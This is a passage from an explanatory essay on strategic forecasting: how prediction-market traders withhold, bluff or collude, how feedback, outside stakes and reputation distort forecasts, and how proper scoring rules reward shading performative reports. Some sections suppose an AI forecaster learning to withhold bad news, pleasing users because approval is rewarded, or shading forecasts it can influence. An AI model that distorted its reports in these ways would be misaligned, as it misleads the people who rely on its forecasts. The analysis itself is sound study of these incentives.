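H(Bob's reading, given the price he sees) − H(Bob's reading, given the coin)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The second term is the noise in his sensor, 0.722 bits, which Alice can't affect. If she stays silent, his reading is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the first term is 1 and he earns 0.278. Once she has reported, anyone can predict his reading with 68% accuracy. The first term falls to 0.904 and his profit to 0.182.

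In the launch example, Alice's report contains no information about the software, but it changes the value of what Bob knows. His knowledge becomes decisive if the hardware is ready, because the software alone then settles the launch, and worthless if the hardware isn't ready. On average he gains from hearing her report, so she keeps quiet.

### Why silence beats bluffing

Alice could also lie. Suppose the hardware isn't ready, but she moves the market to 50% as if it were. If Bob trusts her and the software is ready, he moves it to 100%. She then moves it to 0% and collects an infinite payment, all at Bob's expense. Honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium here, because if Bob trusted Alice's reports, she would profit by lying.

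Chen and colleagues worked out what happens if Alice must either report honestly or act as if she had good news. With the launch example's numbers, she bluffs one time in three when the hardware isn't ready. Bob allows for this by moving the market only to 75% when the software is ready. When she bluffs, Alice loses 0.585 bits on her first turn and has an even chance of earning 2 bits on her second. Her expected total is 0.415 bits, the same as she would get by reporting 0% at the start.

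That is less than the 0.5 bits she would make by saying nothing, but the rules of this restricted game forbid silence. The 2010 paper proves that when two traders' signals are independent and the market opens at the prior probability, silence leaves Bob with the smallest profit of any first move he understands. Bluffing is most dangerous to traders who are too trusting, whereas Alice profits from silence even if everyone knows what she is doing. A sponsor looking only for false reports would miss silence, the more reliable way to withhold information.

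### Substitutes and complements

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) describes the difference between the two examples with terms economists use for goods. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. In the coin example, Bob's reading is worth 0.278 bits alone but 0.182 to someone who has Alice's. In the launch example, Bob's information is worth 0.311 bits alone but 0.5 to someone who has Alice's information.

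Alice can also reveal part of what she knows, or a noisy version of it, so a full definition has to cover hints as well. Let V be the score that a forecaster can expect from given information. For two traders, the signals A and B are strong substitutes if

V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A)

for every partial or noisy version A′ of A, and if the same holds with A and B exchanged. Reversing the inequality gives strong complements. When the inequalities are strict, Chen and Waggoner prove two results for markets with any number of traders:

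- If the signals are strong substitutes, traders reveal what they know immediately in every equilibrium.
- If the signals are strong complements, traders delay for as long as possible in every equilibrium.

Each result has a converse. For example, if the signals aren't strong substitutes, then for some order of the traders' turns, no equilibrium reveals all the information immediately.

Chen and Waggoner's results generalise earlier ones for the logarithmic rule. The 2007 paper showed that immediate honesty is an equilibrium when signals are independent given the outcome, as with the two sensors, and there are finitely many traders and turns. The 2010 paper added that it is the only equilibrium if every signal is informative and no two signals lead to the same belief. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami showed separately in 2008 that when signals are independent of each other, as in the launch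 example, honesty is in general not an equilibrium in a market with no last turn. The joint 2010 paper extends this to any finite market where at least one trader has more than one turn, provided each trader's signal always adds something to what the others know.

Whether an informed forecaster should trade early or wait depends on where its information comes from. Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, distinguish noisy measurements of the outcome itself from observations of different attributes that jointly determine it. Researchers usually treat measurements, such as readings from two sensors, as independent given the outcome. Observations of attributes, such as a car's age and its mileage, are almost never independent in this sense. Two AI systems that estimate the same quantity from separate samples should therefore trade early. If each monitors a different part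 of a supply chain that fails when any part fails, both have reason to wait.

Many cases are mixed. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) cites the pair's earlier work, in which a trader with a single bit of information does best by revealing part of it immediately and the rest at the end. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives efficient ways to calculate Alice's best first move in some of these cases, for example when she has only a few possible signals and the scoring rule is smooth enough, but it doesn't solve the three-turn game in general.

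Whether signals are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule, so a sponsor might hope to choose a rule that makes everyone reveal their information early. Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way to do this, with largely negative results. They also found no useful kind of signals that are substitutes under every rule.

These theorems assume a market scoring rule and traders who reason perfectly. According to the 2010 paper, nearly every real prediction market instead matches buyers with sellers. In experiments and field studies of such markets, some attempts at manipulation moved prices and others failed.

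### Accurate at the close, late for the decision

Delay does not necessarily make the final price wrong. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012), Michael Ostrovsky studied markets where traders have unlimited opportunities to trade before the close. He proved that, for a broad class of contracts, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information. This class includes any contract that pays out for only one combination of their information, such as the launch contract.

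This is compatible with the results on delay. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are independent and there is no last turn, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades. The price can still keep approaching the right answer without reaching it.

The delay matters to anyone who must act before the market closes. Suppose the company must book its advertising between Bob's turn and Alice's second turn. If Alice has kept quiet and the software is ready, the market price is 50%, although she and Bob together know whether the launch will happen. This occurs half the time. If she had reported at the start, the price would have been 100% or 0% by then. The closing price is correct whether she reports at the start or waits, so a company that judged the market by its closing prices would not notice the delay.

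One answer is to close the market before booking the advertising. Alice would then have only one turn, so she would report honestly. This works in the example because the order of trading is fixed. When traders can choose when to act, everyone with complementary information wants to trade after the others. The 2010 paper shows that if Alice could choose who goes first in a market with one turn each, she would choose Bob in the launch example and herself in the coin example. An early close may therefore cause a rush of trades in the final minutes, and it prevents the market from using any news that arrives later.

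Honest traders sometimes fail to pool their information too. Suppose the company asks whether exactly one of the two parts will be ready. Alice knows whether the hardware will be ready and Bob knows whether the software will be, but whatever each of them knows, their honest answer is 50%. They agree at once and have no reason to change their minds, although together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. Ostrovsky's theorem doesn't cover this kind of contract.

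When traders' signals are independent given the outcome, and each of n traders has at most ε bits of information that the market lacks, the whole group provably has at most nε. For example, if ten traders each have 0.01 bits left, the market is missing at most 0.1 bits. This limit isn't guaranteed when signals are complements, so a steady price doesn't show that the traders have nothing more to reveal.

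### Changing the payments

A market's sponsor can discourage waiting by paying less for later trades. Chen and colleagues propose multiplying every gain and loss by a factor that shrinks as trading goes on. In the launch example, if the sponsor cuts second-turn payments by more than 38%, Alice's average profit from waiting falls below the 0.311 bits she gets by revealing first.

Cutting payments still leaves traders tempted to bluff, because any fraction of an infinite payment is infinite. The paper proves that when two traders with independent signals take turns trading, the gap between the price and the full-information probability shrinks exponentially in every equilibrium, though it doesn't claim that the traders will be honest. But smaller payments also give traders less reason to look for new information late in the market.

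Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, try to make honesty each trader's best choice whatever the others do. They find that an ordinary market scoring rule achieves honesty only under three conditions:

- Traders act in a fixed order.
- Each acts once and influences the others only through that report.
- Each expects that taking account of what others say will not lower its profit.

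In their design for dropping the first two conditions, each trader reports two numbers, its private belief from before it heard from anyone else and its final belief. The sponsor pays each trader only for its last report of its final belief, based on how much that report improves on another trader's private belief instead of on the previous price. If there are several other traders, the sponsor uses the private belief that would give the trader the highest expected payment if the trader reported honestly.

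Alice then gains nothing by waiting, because the comparison doesn't depend on when she reports. She also can't profit by misleading Bob, because he formed his private belief before she said anything. Lying about her final belief lowers her expected score and can't lead the sponsor to a comparison that is better for her. In the launch example, honest reports would earn Alice and Bob 0.5 bits each on average, which is what the second trader gets in the ordinary market.

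The new design raises the sponsor's average cost in that example from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, and the worst-case cost grows much faster because traders' payments no longer cancel. Under the Brier score, an ordinary market that opens at 50% can cost the sponsor at most 0.25 points, while the new design with ten traders can cost 10 points, or 40 times as much. Under the logarithmic rule, the new design's cost has no upper limit. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no cheaper scheme would remove the incentives to delay and mislead.

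A trader's reported private belief also affects only what others receive, so nothing rewards the trader for reporting it honestly. If Alice knew that the hardware wasn't ready, she could still report a private belief of 100% at no cost to herself. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor would then owe Bob an infinite sum for a final report of 0%. Two traders who agreed to split the proceeds could therefore take all of the sponsor's money.

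Ghoneim and Williamson's last version drops the third condition as well. The sponsor scores both of the trader's numbers and, once the outcome is known, pays whichever amount is larger. Traders can then gain by misreporting. Suppose a trader believes the chance is 50% and the only other trader's private belief is also 50%. Under the Brier score, two honest reports of 50% earn nothing. If the trader instead reports 100% and 0%, one of them is certain to be exactly right and earn 0.25 points. Keeping the third condition is safer, and it has little downside when traders reason well, because extra information never lowers such a trader's expected score.

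## When listeners act on the forecast: profit, outside stakes and reputation

In Kyle's market, the share was worth $60 whether or not anyone bought it. But people use prices and forecasts to make decisions, and those decisions can change the outcome being forecast. A trader may then lose money on correct information, a company may gain by pushing the forecast up, and a good warning may make whoever gave it look foolish.

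### Selling on bad news

Suppose a hedge fund learns that a company's planned expansion will fail. It shorts the stock by selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The price falls, and the company's managers notice and cancel the expansion. The company is now worth more, so the fund earns less than it expected and may lose money.

Something like this happened to Coca-Cola in November 2000, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was in talks to buy Quaker Oats. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% that day and 2% the next. The board then rejected the deal, and the shares rose 8% the day after. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015), in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, use the case to introduce a model in which traders see this coming. It has four steps:

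1. A firm's prospects are good or bad, with equal probability. A speculator who knows which may or may not be in the market.
2. The speculator buys one share, sells one share or does nothing. A noise trader does one of the same three things at random.
3. A market maker sees only the total order and sets the price equal to the value it expects, allowing for what the firm's manager will do next.
4. The manager, who also sees the total order, expands the firm, cuts it back or keeps to the existing plan.

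The firm should expand if its prospects are good and cut back if they are bad. The manager wants only to maximise the firm's value.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. If the firm keeps to its plan, a share is worth $100 with good prospects and $60 with bad ones. The right change adds $15 a share, the wrong one subtracts $15, and either costs $1 to carry out. The speculator is present half the time.

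| Manager's decision | Value if prospects are good | Value if prospects are bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | $114 | $44 | $70 |
| Keep to the plan | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Cut back | $84 | $74 | $10 |

The market maker can predict the manager's decision as well as the speculator can. The speculator's only advantage is knowing whether prospects are good or bad, and that matters much less once the firm has cut back.

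Suppose prospects are bad, the speculator sells and the noise trader does nothing. The market maker and the manager see a total order of one share sold and put the chance of good prospects at one third. The manager cuts back, the price is $77.33, and the share is worth $74, so the speculator makes $3.33. If the manager had ignored the market, the price would have been $73.33 and the share worth $60, so the speculator would have made $13.33.

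Here are the speculator's profits before trading costs, averaged over the noise trader's three possible moves, if the market maker expects the speculator to trade on both good and bad news.

| | Manager ignores the market | Manager acts on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Sell on bad news | $11.11 | $7.78 |
| Buy on good news | $11.11 | $14.44 |

Now suppose that trading costs $10 a share, including the profit the money could have earned elsewhere. The speculator trades on both good and bad news if the manager ignores the market, but if the manager pays attention to it, the speculator buys on good news and does nothing on bad. The market maker comes to expect this, which lowers the profit from buying to $13.33, still enough to cover the cost.

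Edmans and colleagues prove that when trading is informative enough to change the manager's decision, there is always a range of trading costs for which buying on good news but ignoring bad news is the only equilibrium in which the speculator doesn't randomise. The opposite pattern, selling on bad news but ignoring good news, is never the only such equilibrium, whatever the trading cost.

When nobody buys, the market maker lowers the price only a little, because it can't tell whether a speculator has bad news and is staying out or there is no speculator at all. In the illustration, good news raises the price by $9.17 on average, while bad news lowers it by only $3.06. The price falls the rest of the way later, when everyone learns the truth.

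The firm is also worse off. If the speculator sold on bad news, the manager would cut back two times in three. When the speculator stays out, the manager cuts back only if the noise trader happens to sell, which is one time in three. More bad projects therefore survive, even though the manager doesn't want to keep them.

The effect is stronger when the manager's decision matters more. Suppose the right change adds $25 a share instead of $15. After a cutback, the share is worth $84 if prospects are bad and $74 if they are good. If a speculator sells on bad news when the noise trader places no order, it gets $80.67 for a share worth $84. It loses $3.33 before costs, even though it was right about the firm and traded in the right direction.

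If the decision matters enough, a speculator with good news may even want to sell, so that the manager wrongly cuts back and damages the firm. Edmans and colleagues also describe earlier work by Goldstein and Guembel in which a trader with no information does the same.

### When bad news travels as fast as good

The asymmetry disappears if any of these conditions fails:

- Trading has to be able to change the decision. In the original illustration, the sale of one share wouldn't be enough if changing the plan cost $5 a share or more. A signed merger agreement or a manager bent on expansion has a similar effect.
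- The market has to be unsure whether an informed trader is present. If everyone knows that one is, a total order of one share sold reveals the bad news completely. The speculator then earns nothing from that order whatever the manager does.
- The response has to help the firm. If a falling price makes lenders withdraw or customers leave, the sale makes the bad news worse, and a short seller gains from that.

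The asymmetry remains even if the speculator already owns shares in the firm. Because a better decision raises the value of those shares, the speculator has an extra reason to sell on bad news, but it has an equally strong extra reason to buy on good news.

The evidence that traders hold back is indirect. Hewlett-Packard's shares fell 19% in September 2001 when it announced that it would buy Compaq. The board was unanimous, so sellers had little reason to fear a reversal. The shares rose 17% when Walter Hewlett, a board member and the son of a founder, came out against the deal. Sellers can lose when a company changes course, as this case and Coca-Cola's show, but neither case shows anyone staying out of the market for that reason. Edmans and colleagues accept that nobody can observe this directly. They cite better evidence that managers respond to the market, a large study by Luo (2005)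 which found that companies are more likely to call off an acquisition if the market reacts badly.

### A stake in the decision

The speculator cared about the manager's decision only because it changed the share price, but some forecasters gain from the decision itself. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a prediction market on the coming flu season and uses the final price to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker with good data can make money in the market by reporting honestly, but it can also sell more vaccine by pushing the price up.

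Their model uses the logarithmic market scoring rule and gives two traders one turn each. The vaccine maker trades first. The second trader has no stake in vaccine sales but knows that the vaccine maker does.

Suppose the vaccine maker's data imply that the chance of a severe season is either 60% or 20%. The other trader has no data and has to infer which it is from the vaccine maker's report. Convincing the other trader that the data imply 60% would bring the vaccine maker extra sales worth 1 bit in the market's units of payment. If the data imply 20%, the vaccine maker loses an average of 0.48 bits in the market by reporting 60%, so it would lie. The other trader knows this and can't trust a report of 60%.

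The market can still get the right answer, because the penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie. A vaccine maker whose data indicate 20% would lose slightly more than 1 bit by reporting 76%, which wouldn't be worthwhile even if everyone believed it, so it reports 20%. If its data indicate 60%, it would lose only 0.09 bits by reporting 76%, so it can make that report to prove that the season looks severe. The other trader understands this and moves the price back to 60%.

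The final price is right in both cases, although the vaccine maker exaggerates in one. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers get costly degrees because less able workers would find it too expensive to do the same.

They prove that an equilibrium in which the vaccine maker always reports one number for alarming data and a different one for reassuring data exists exactly when

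Y_H ≥ Y_T

Here Y_H is the highest probability that the vaccine maker would be willing to report in order to be believed when its data are alarming, and Y_T is the same limit when its data are reassuring. In the illustration, Y_H is about 96.5% and Y_T is about 76%, so the condition holds. The condition is not enough to ensure plain honesty, in which the vaccine maker reports exactly what it believes. Plain honesty fails whenever the vaccine maker would gain more from a believed lie than it would lose by telling it.

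The condition Y_H ≥ Y_T can fail if persuading the market matters more to a vaccine maker with reassuring data than to one with alarming data. Suppose the agency buys extra vaccine whenever the final price is above 30%, and the other trader now has data too. If the season will be severe, that trader's data will probably push the price above 30% anyway. Convincing the market that its data is alarming might then be worth only 0.05 bits to a vaccine maker whose data really is alarming, but still 1 bit to one whose data is reassuring. Y_H falls to 72% while Y_T stays at 76%. A vaccine maker with reassuring data would then copy any report that one with alarming data would be willing to make, so some information never reaches the price.

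Even when the condition holds, other equilibria exist in which the vaccine maker gives the same report regardless of its data. Chen and colleagues give reasons to think the informative equilibria are more natural, but they can't rule out the others.

All this assumes that everyone knows about the stake. If traders are unsure whether it exists, and it is large enough, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information. A vaccine maker with no stake would honestly report 60% after seeing alarming data, so the other trader has to give that report some weight. A vaccine maker with a hidden stake and reassuring data can then benefit by making the same report. Customers of an AI company that sells forecasts without disclosing who else pays it face the same uncertainty.

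Some traders in real prediction markets have had outside stakes. Chen and colleagues cite a study of the 1999 Berlin state election, in which a party emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts to influence voters. The price moved, but only temporarily.

### Forecasters who can change the event

Some traders can change the outcome they bet on, unlike the vaccine maker, who can't make the flu worse. A software engineer who bets on a release date can delay the release, and a referee who bets on a match can decide it. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study a market in which the traders determine the outcome.

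Alice and Bob each have private information. Alice trades first in a market that opens at 0.5, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the outcome is the average of the two votes. The votes stand for actions that affect the event, such as finishing one's part of a product on time. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly.

If Alice moves the price above 0.5, she will vote 1 whatever she thinks, because a higher outcome pays her more. If Bob trades, he knows how she will vote and can choose between outcomes of 1 and 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, the market form of the Brier score, he earns the square of the distance between Alice's price and the outcome, so he votes for whichever outcome is further from her price. The two are equally far away at a price of 0.75, and above that he votes against her.

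If Alice expects Bob to trade, she therefore sets the price at exactly 0.75. Bob votes with her and moves the price to 1. Together they take the largest profit the market can pay, with 75% going to Alice and 25% to Bob. They never need to speak to each other. (If Alice thinks Bob leans towards 0, she sets the price at 0.25 and they do the same thing in the other direction.)

If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict an honest vote, and the equilibrium is quite different. Suppose Bob is certain to stay out of the market and Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that he favours 1. She plans to vote 1 herself, so she expects an outcome of 0.875 and sets the price there. An outsider can work out what she knows from this price, as long as her information tells her something about Bob's. In the collusive equilibrium, a price of 0.75 shows only which way she thinks Bob leans.

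Collusion can arise even when Bob is likely to stay out. In this example, Alice sets the price at 0.75 unless the probability that Bob stays out is more than about 95%.

When Bob does trade, the closing price is always exactly right because he knows both votes. A sponsor who judged the market by its accuracy would think it was working perfectly, even if the product launched late because two people had bet on a delay. The model is an extreme case because Alice and Bob alone decide the outcome. One trader in a national election has almost no influence on the result, but an AI agent that forecasts when it will finish writing a program has a good deal of influence over the date.

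### When a heeded warning looks false

The prophet's dilemma, discussed earlier as a problem of logic in which every public forecast of an epidemic was wrong, is also a problem of reputation. In the Bible, Jonah warns Nineveh that it will be destroyed. The people repent, and Jonah is annoyed when the city survives and his prediction proves wrong.

Suppose an AI warns power companies about 100 transformers, correctly giving each a 70% chance of failing within a month if nobody replaces it. The companies replace 80 of them before they fail. Of the other 20, 14 fail. Someone who sees only the 100 warnings and 14 failures may conclude that the AI greatly exaggerates the risk.

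A forecaster can protect its record by giving lower probabilities or by waiting until it is too late for anyone to act. It can also say that the transformer will probably fail unless the company replaces it. That forecast is more informative, but nobody can check it once the company has replaced the transformer.

The economist Alex Tabarrok has applied the dilemma to politicians, who may spend too little on precautions because successful ones look unnecessary. But a politician who ignores a danger that becomes a disaster is likely to lose office, and people are sometimes grateful for a warning even if nothing happens.

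In financial markets, a trusted investor's forecast can come true at first and then turn out wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a famous investor says that private equity funds, which buy companies that don't trade on a stock exchange, are a poor investment. Followers take their money out, and the value of stakes in the funds falls, as the investor predicted. But the fund managers now have less money and put it only into their best prospects. If four companies would return 15%, 12%, 9% and 6%, a fund that buys all four earns 10.5% on average, while one that can afford only the best two earns 13.5%. Because returns rose after the warning, the investor looks wrong.

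Investors would need many repetitions to learn from warnings like this. If returns kept recovering afterward, people would start buying as soon as prices dipped, and the pattern would fade. Rare disasters don't provide enough repetitions for that. A country may get one serious pandemic warning in a generation, and voters can't learn from that how to judge whoever gives the next one.

That seems right, but it means the dilemma is much weaker for ordinary market forecasts than for pandemics. The private equity story also works only if fund managers can tell good prospects from bad, and it would be hard to test because returns change for many other reasons.

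An AI that warns thousands of customers provides many cases to check, even if each customer faces a disaster only once. Its owner could look only at the ignored warnings, where 14 failures out of 20 is a 70% failure rate. This check is imperfect because customers may ignore the warnings they have good reason to doubt.

### Wanting to look well informed

Reputation can distort a forecast even if nobody acts on it. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies forecasters who want the market to think they have good information. At first, the forecasters don't know how good they are, and neither does the market. The market judges how good each forecaster's information was from the forecast and the later outcome.

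Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A forecaster's private data point to 4% and are as precise as the public information, so its honest forecast is 3%, halfway between the two. The paper's formulas then give the following forecasts.

| What the forecaster wants | Forecast |
|---|---|
| To be accurate | 3.0% |
| To look well informed, when readers take forecasts at face value | 2.5% |
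| To look well informed, when readers understand its motives | "high", which readers take to mean 2.6% |
| To come first in a large contest | 3.2% |

The forecaster reports 2.5% to make its private data look more accurate. Its data indicate growth of 4%, but it expects growth of about 3%. If it forecast 3%, readers who took that as honest would work out the 4% figure, which the forecaster expects to be wrong by a full point. It would rather have readers think that the data indicated 3%, and someone with such data would honestly forecast 2.5%. It therefore shades its forecast towards what everyone already believed.

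Readers who understand this can't simply correct for it, because the forecaster would then shade its forecast further and they would have to correct again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals the forecaster's exact information. In one equilibrium that reveals some of it, the forecaster says only whether its data are above or below the public expectation, and readers take "above" as a forecast of 2.6% and "below" as a forecast of 1.4%. These forecasts are unbiased, but the forecaster's concern for its reputation makes them vague.

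Forecasters who know their own ability better than the market does tend to exaggerate instead, because good forecasters have more reason to depart from the public expectation. If the market commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, they do best by being honest, at least when forecasts don't affect the outcome.

A contest with one prize leads forecasters to exaggerate for a different reason. Most forecasts cluster near 2%, so a forecaster who is right about an unusual outcome shares the prize with fewer rivals. In the example, this raises the weight on private data from 50% to about 62%. Public attention can create the same incentive outside formal contests. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013) point out in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of that attention, which rewards coming first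 much more than coming second.

The evidence suggests that human analysts exaggerate rather than stay close to the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of company earnings forecasts which find that analysts put too much weight on their own information. The contest model predicts this, but the finding also fits analysts who know their own ability. Other researchers have questioned the strength of some of the statistical evidence.

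Most of the analysis assumes that forecasts don't change the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen relax this assumption for analysts whose forecasts affect the share price they are predicting. To forecast honestly, an analyst then has to allow for how other analysts' forecasts will affect the price. Reputation and contests distort forecasts relative to that honest forecast in much the same ways as when forecasts don't change the outcome.

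### Spending credibility

A forecaster can also sacrifice a good reputation for profit. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) study insiders who make public announcements and trade on the resulting price changes, for example by speaking negatively about a share and buying it after the price falls.

Benabou and Laroque show that an insider can mislead the public repeatedly if the insider's information is imperfect. Honest people with imperfect information are sometimes wrong too, so the public can't tell a lie from a mistake and never becomes certain that the insider is dishonest.

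A market guru can lie without losing much trust if honest gurus are sometimes wrong too. Suppose the public is 90% sure that a guru is honest. If honest gurus were never wrong, one wrong forecast would reduce that confidence to zero. Now suppose honest gurus are right 80% of the time, while dishonest ones have equally good information but lie roughly a quarter of the time, so they are right 65% of the time. One wrong forecast then lowers the public's confidence only from 90% to 84%, and a correct one raises it back to 86%. The guru can tell a profitable lie, rebuild some trust with a few honest forecasts and lie again.

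Benabou and Laroque's model includes some insiders who are always honest, whom the dishonest ones can imitate to gain a reputation for honesty. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders* drops this assumption. In this model, traders who care little about future profits would mislead the market whenever people listened, so people ignore them. Traders who care enough about future profits tell the truth when they have information, but they may still pretend to have information when they have none, especially if they are seldom informed.

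### Which of these payoffs an AI can have

Most of these models describe people, who want money and have careers. Even if an AI wants neither money nor a career, its owner or its training can give it some of the same payoffs.

Of these incentives, trading profit applies most easily to AI. If developers reward an AI for its profits from real trades, the reward depends partly on how managers respond to those trades, so the AI could learn to withhold bad news. It probably couldn't learn this from historical prices alone, because the companies in the data make the same decisions whatever a simulated trader does. An AI that does part of the work it is forecasting can also influence the outcome directly.

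An AI can have an outside stake because its owner sells vaccines, but it can also acquire one in training. If developers reward it when users approve of its answers, it has a stake in telling users what they like to hear. Perhaps nobody, including the developers, knows exactly what that stake is. The informative equilibria of Chen and colleagues may then not apply, because they depend on everyone knowing the stake.

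Reputation is a more mixed case. A forecaster can be penalized for a heeded warning even if it has no career to protect. If training data record only whether each transformer failed, the 80 warnings that prevented failures count as errors. They also count as errors if a company uses the same data to compare two versions of its model and keeps the one with the better record.

Other reputational motives are harder to apply to an AI. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite findings that older forecasters depart further from the consensus and older fund managers invest more boldly. Researchers explain these findings by what people learn about their own ability over their careers. An AI can answer thousands of test questions before its release. If the results are public, they leave little doubt about its ability, so it has little to gain by shading its forecasts towards the consensus. If only the developer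 sees the results, the developer knows more about the AI's ability than its customers do, which encourages exaggeration.

The risk of losing credibility may restrain an AI forecaster less than a human one. A person caught lying can't easily start again, but a company can withdraw a discredited model and release another under a new name. Its customers then have to decide whether the bad record belongs to the old model or to the company.

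## Rewarding accuracy when the report moves the outcome

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy, with no money or reputation at stake, may still gain by distorting its report. If the report can change the outcome, the forecaster can improve its accuracy score either by predicting the event better or by making the event easier to predict.

For rain, the expected Brier penalty was q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q was the forecaster's belief and p its report. When the report affects the event, f(p) takes the place of q, and the expected penalty becomes

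f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

If the forecaster reports honestly, the second part, the squared gap between report and belief, is still zero. But the forecaster can now also reduce the first part, the uncertainty of the event, by choosing a report that makes the event more certain to happen or more certain not to. Boeken and colleagues split the expected score under any proper rule into uncertainty and inaccuracy in the same way, so this incentive isn't specific to the Brier score.

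### How a score creates a stake

Suppose the forecaster reports 80%. Its Brier penalty is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so it is 0.6 points better off if the event happens. For a report of p, this difference is 2p − 1 points. It is zero at 50%, and its size grows as the report moves away from 50%. Below 50% the difference is negative, so the forecaster is better off if the event doesn't happen.

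Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, because it has to reward a confident forecaster for being right. A weather forecaster has the same stake but can't affect whether it rains.

To find the best report, multiply out the expected penalty, which gives p² − 2p f(p) + f(p). Its slope is zero when

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function, or how many points the true chance rises for each point added to the forecast. The left side is how far the report exceeds the belief. The right side is the forecaster's influence multiplied by half its stake. If the influence or the stake is zero, the forecaster has no reason to shade its report. The condition holds when f is smooth and the best report lies between 0% and 100%.

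Take a forecast of whether a start-up will raise the money it needs. Investors read the forecast, and a hopeful one brings some of them in. Let the response function be

f(p) = 0.6 + a(p − 0.6)

If a = 0.4, each 10 points added to the forecast add 4 points to the true chance. The only honest forecast is 60% for any value of a except 1, when every forecast matches the true chance.

| Forecast | True chance once published | Uncertainty | Squared gap | Expected penalty |
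|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.2304 | 0.0036 | 0.2340 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.2176 | 0.0144 | 0.2320 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.2016 | 0.0324 | 0.2340 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.1824 | 0.0576 | 0.2400 |

The condition becomes 0.6(p − 0.6) = 0.4(p − 0.5), so p = 0.8. The forecaster reports 80% while believing 68%. This lowers its penalty by only about 3%, but a forecaster that maximises its score will take any gain.

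### Exaggeration and understatement

If a is negative, a higher forecast makes the event less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) gives two ways this can happen in an election: a candidate's supporters may stay home because victory looks certain, or the other side may work harder because it is behind.

If a = −0.4, the condition becomes 1.4(p − 0.6) = −0.4(p − 0.5), so the forecaster reports about 57.8% while believing about 60.9%. It still scores higher if the event happens, because its report is above 50%. But lowering its forecast now makes the event more likely, so it understates the probability.

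The error is about 3 points, compared with 12 when a = 0.4. With a self-fulfilling forecast, the true chance follows the report, so each point of shading widens the gap between the two by only 0.6 points. With a self-defeating forecast, the true chance moves the other way, so each point widens the gap by 1.4 points. The forecaster therefore shades a self-defeating forecast less, because shading reduces its accuracy score more.

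When the honest forecast is below 50%, the distortion runs in the opposite direction. If the honest forecast were 40% and a were 0.4, the forecaster would report 20% while believing 32%. A self-fulfilling effect therefore pushes forecasts too far from 50% in either direction, and a self-defeating effect pushes them too close to it.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived a general formula for the self-fulfilling case. If the honest forecast is h and a is less than one half, the best report under the Brier score is

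h + a(h − ½)/(1 − 2a)

unless this lies outside the range from 0% to 100%, in which case the forecaster reports the nearer end. Chan also proved that no strictly proper rule makes h the best report in this model unless h is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan's second model is closer to an election, because only confident forecasts change the result much. The further a forecast is from 50%, the more it pulls the true chance back towards 50%. Suppose a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning if the published forecast were 50%. By Chan's formula, the honest public forecast is about 73%. A forecast of about 68% gets the best Brier score, though the candidate's chance is then about 76%.

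### When the forecaster announces certainty

In the start-up example, the best report rises quickly as a increases. It reaches 100% when a is about 0.44, though the true chance is then only 78%. Once a is above one half, the penalty has no minimum between 0% and 100%, so the best report is always one of those two, whichever is nearer to the honest forecast. If the honest forecast is exactly 50%, both score equally well, and the score doesn't determine whether the forecaster promotes the event or prevents it.

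The logarithmic score prevents false certainty because its penalty has no upper limit. The condition for the best report becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p))

This table compares the two scores when the honest forecast is 60%.

| Influence a | Brier: report | Brier: true chance | Logarithmic: report | Logarithmic: true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 57.8% | 60.9% | 57.8% | 60.9% |
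| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 60.6% |
| 0.4 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 73.1% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84.0% | 89.8% | 77.9% |

The two rules give almost the same result when the report stays near 50%, but the logarithmic score restrains confident forecasts much more. With that score, the forecaster's report is still 8 points away from its belief when a = 0.4.

### Why the honest report almost never scores best

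Suppose the start-up's forecaster moves its report from an honest 60% to 61%, with a = 0.4. The true chance rises to 60.4%, which reduces the uncertainty part of the penalty by about 0.0008. The report is now 0.6 points above the forecaster's belief, and the square of that gap adds less than 0.00004 to the penalty. For small steps, the reduction is proportional to the size of the step and the addition is proportional to its square, so a small first step away from honesty nearly always lowers the total penalty.

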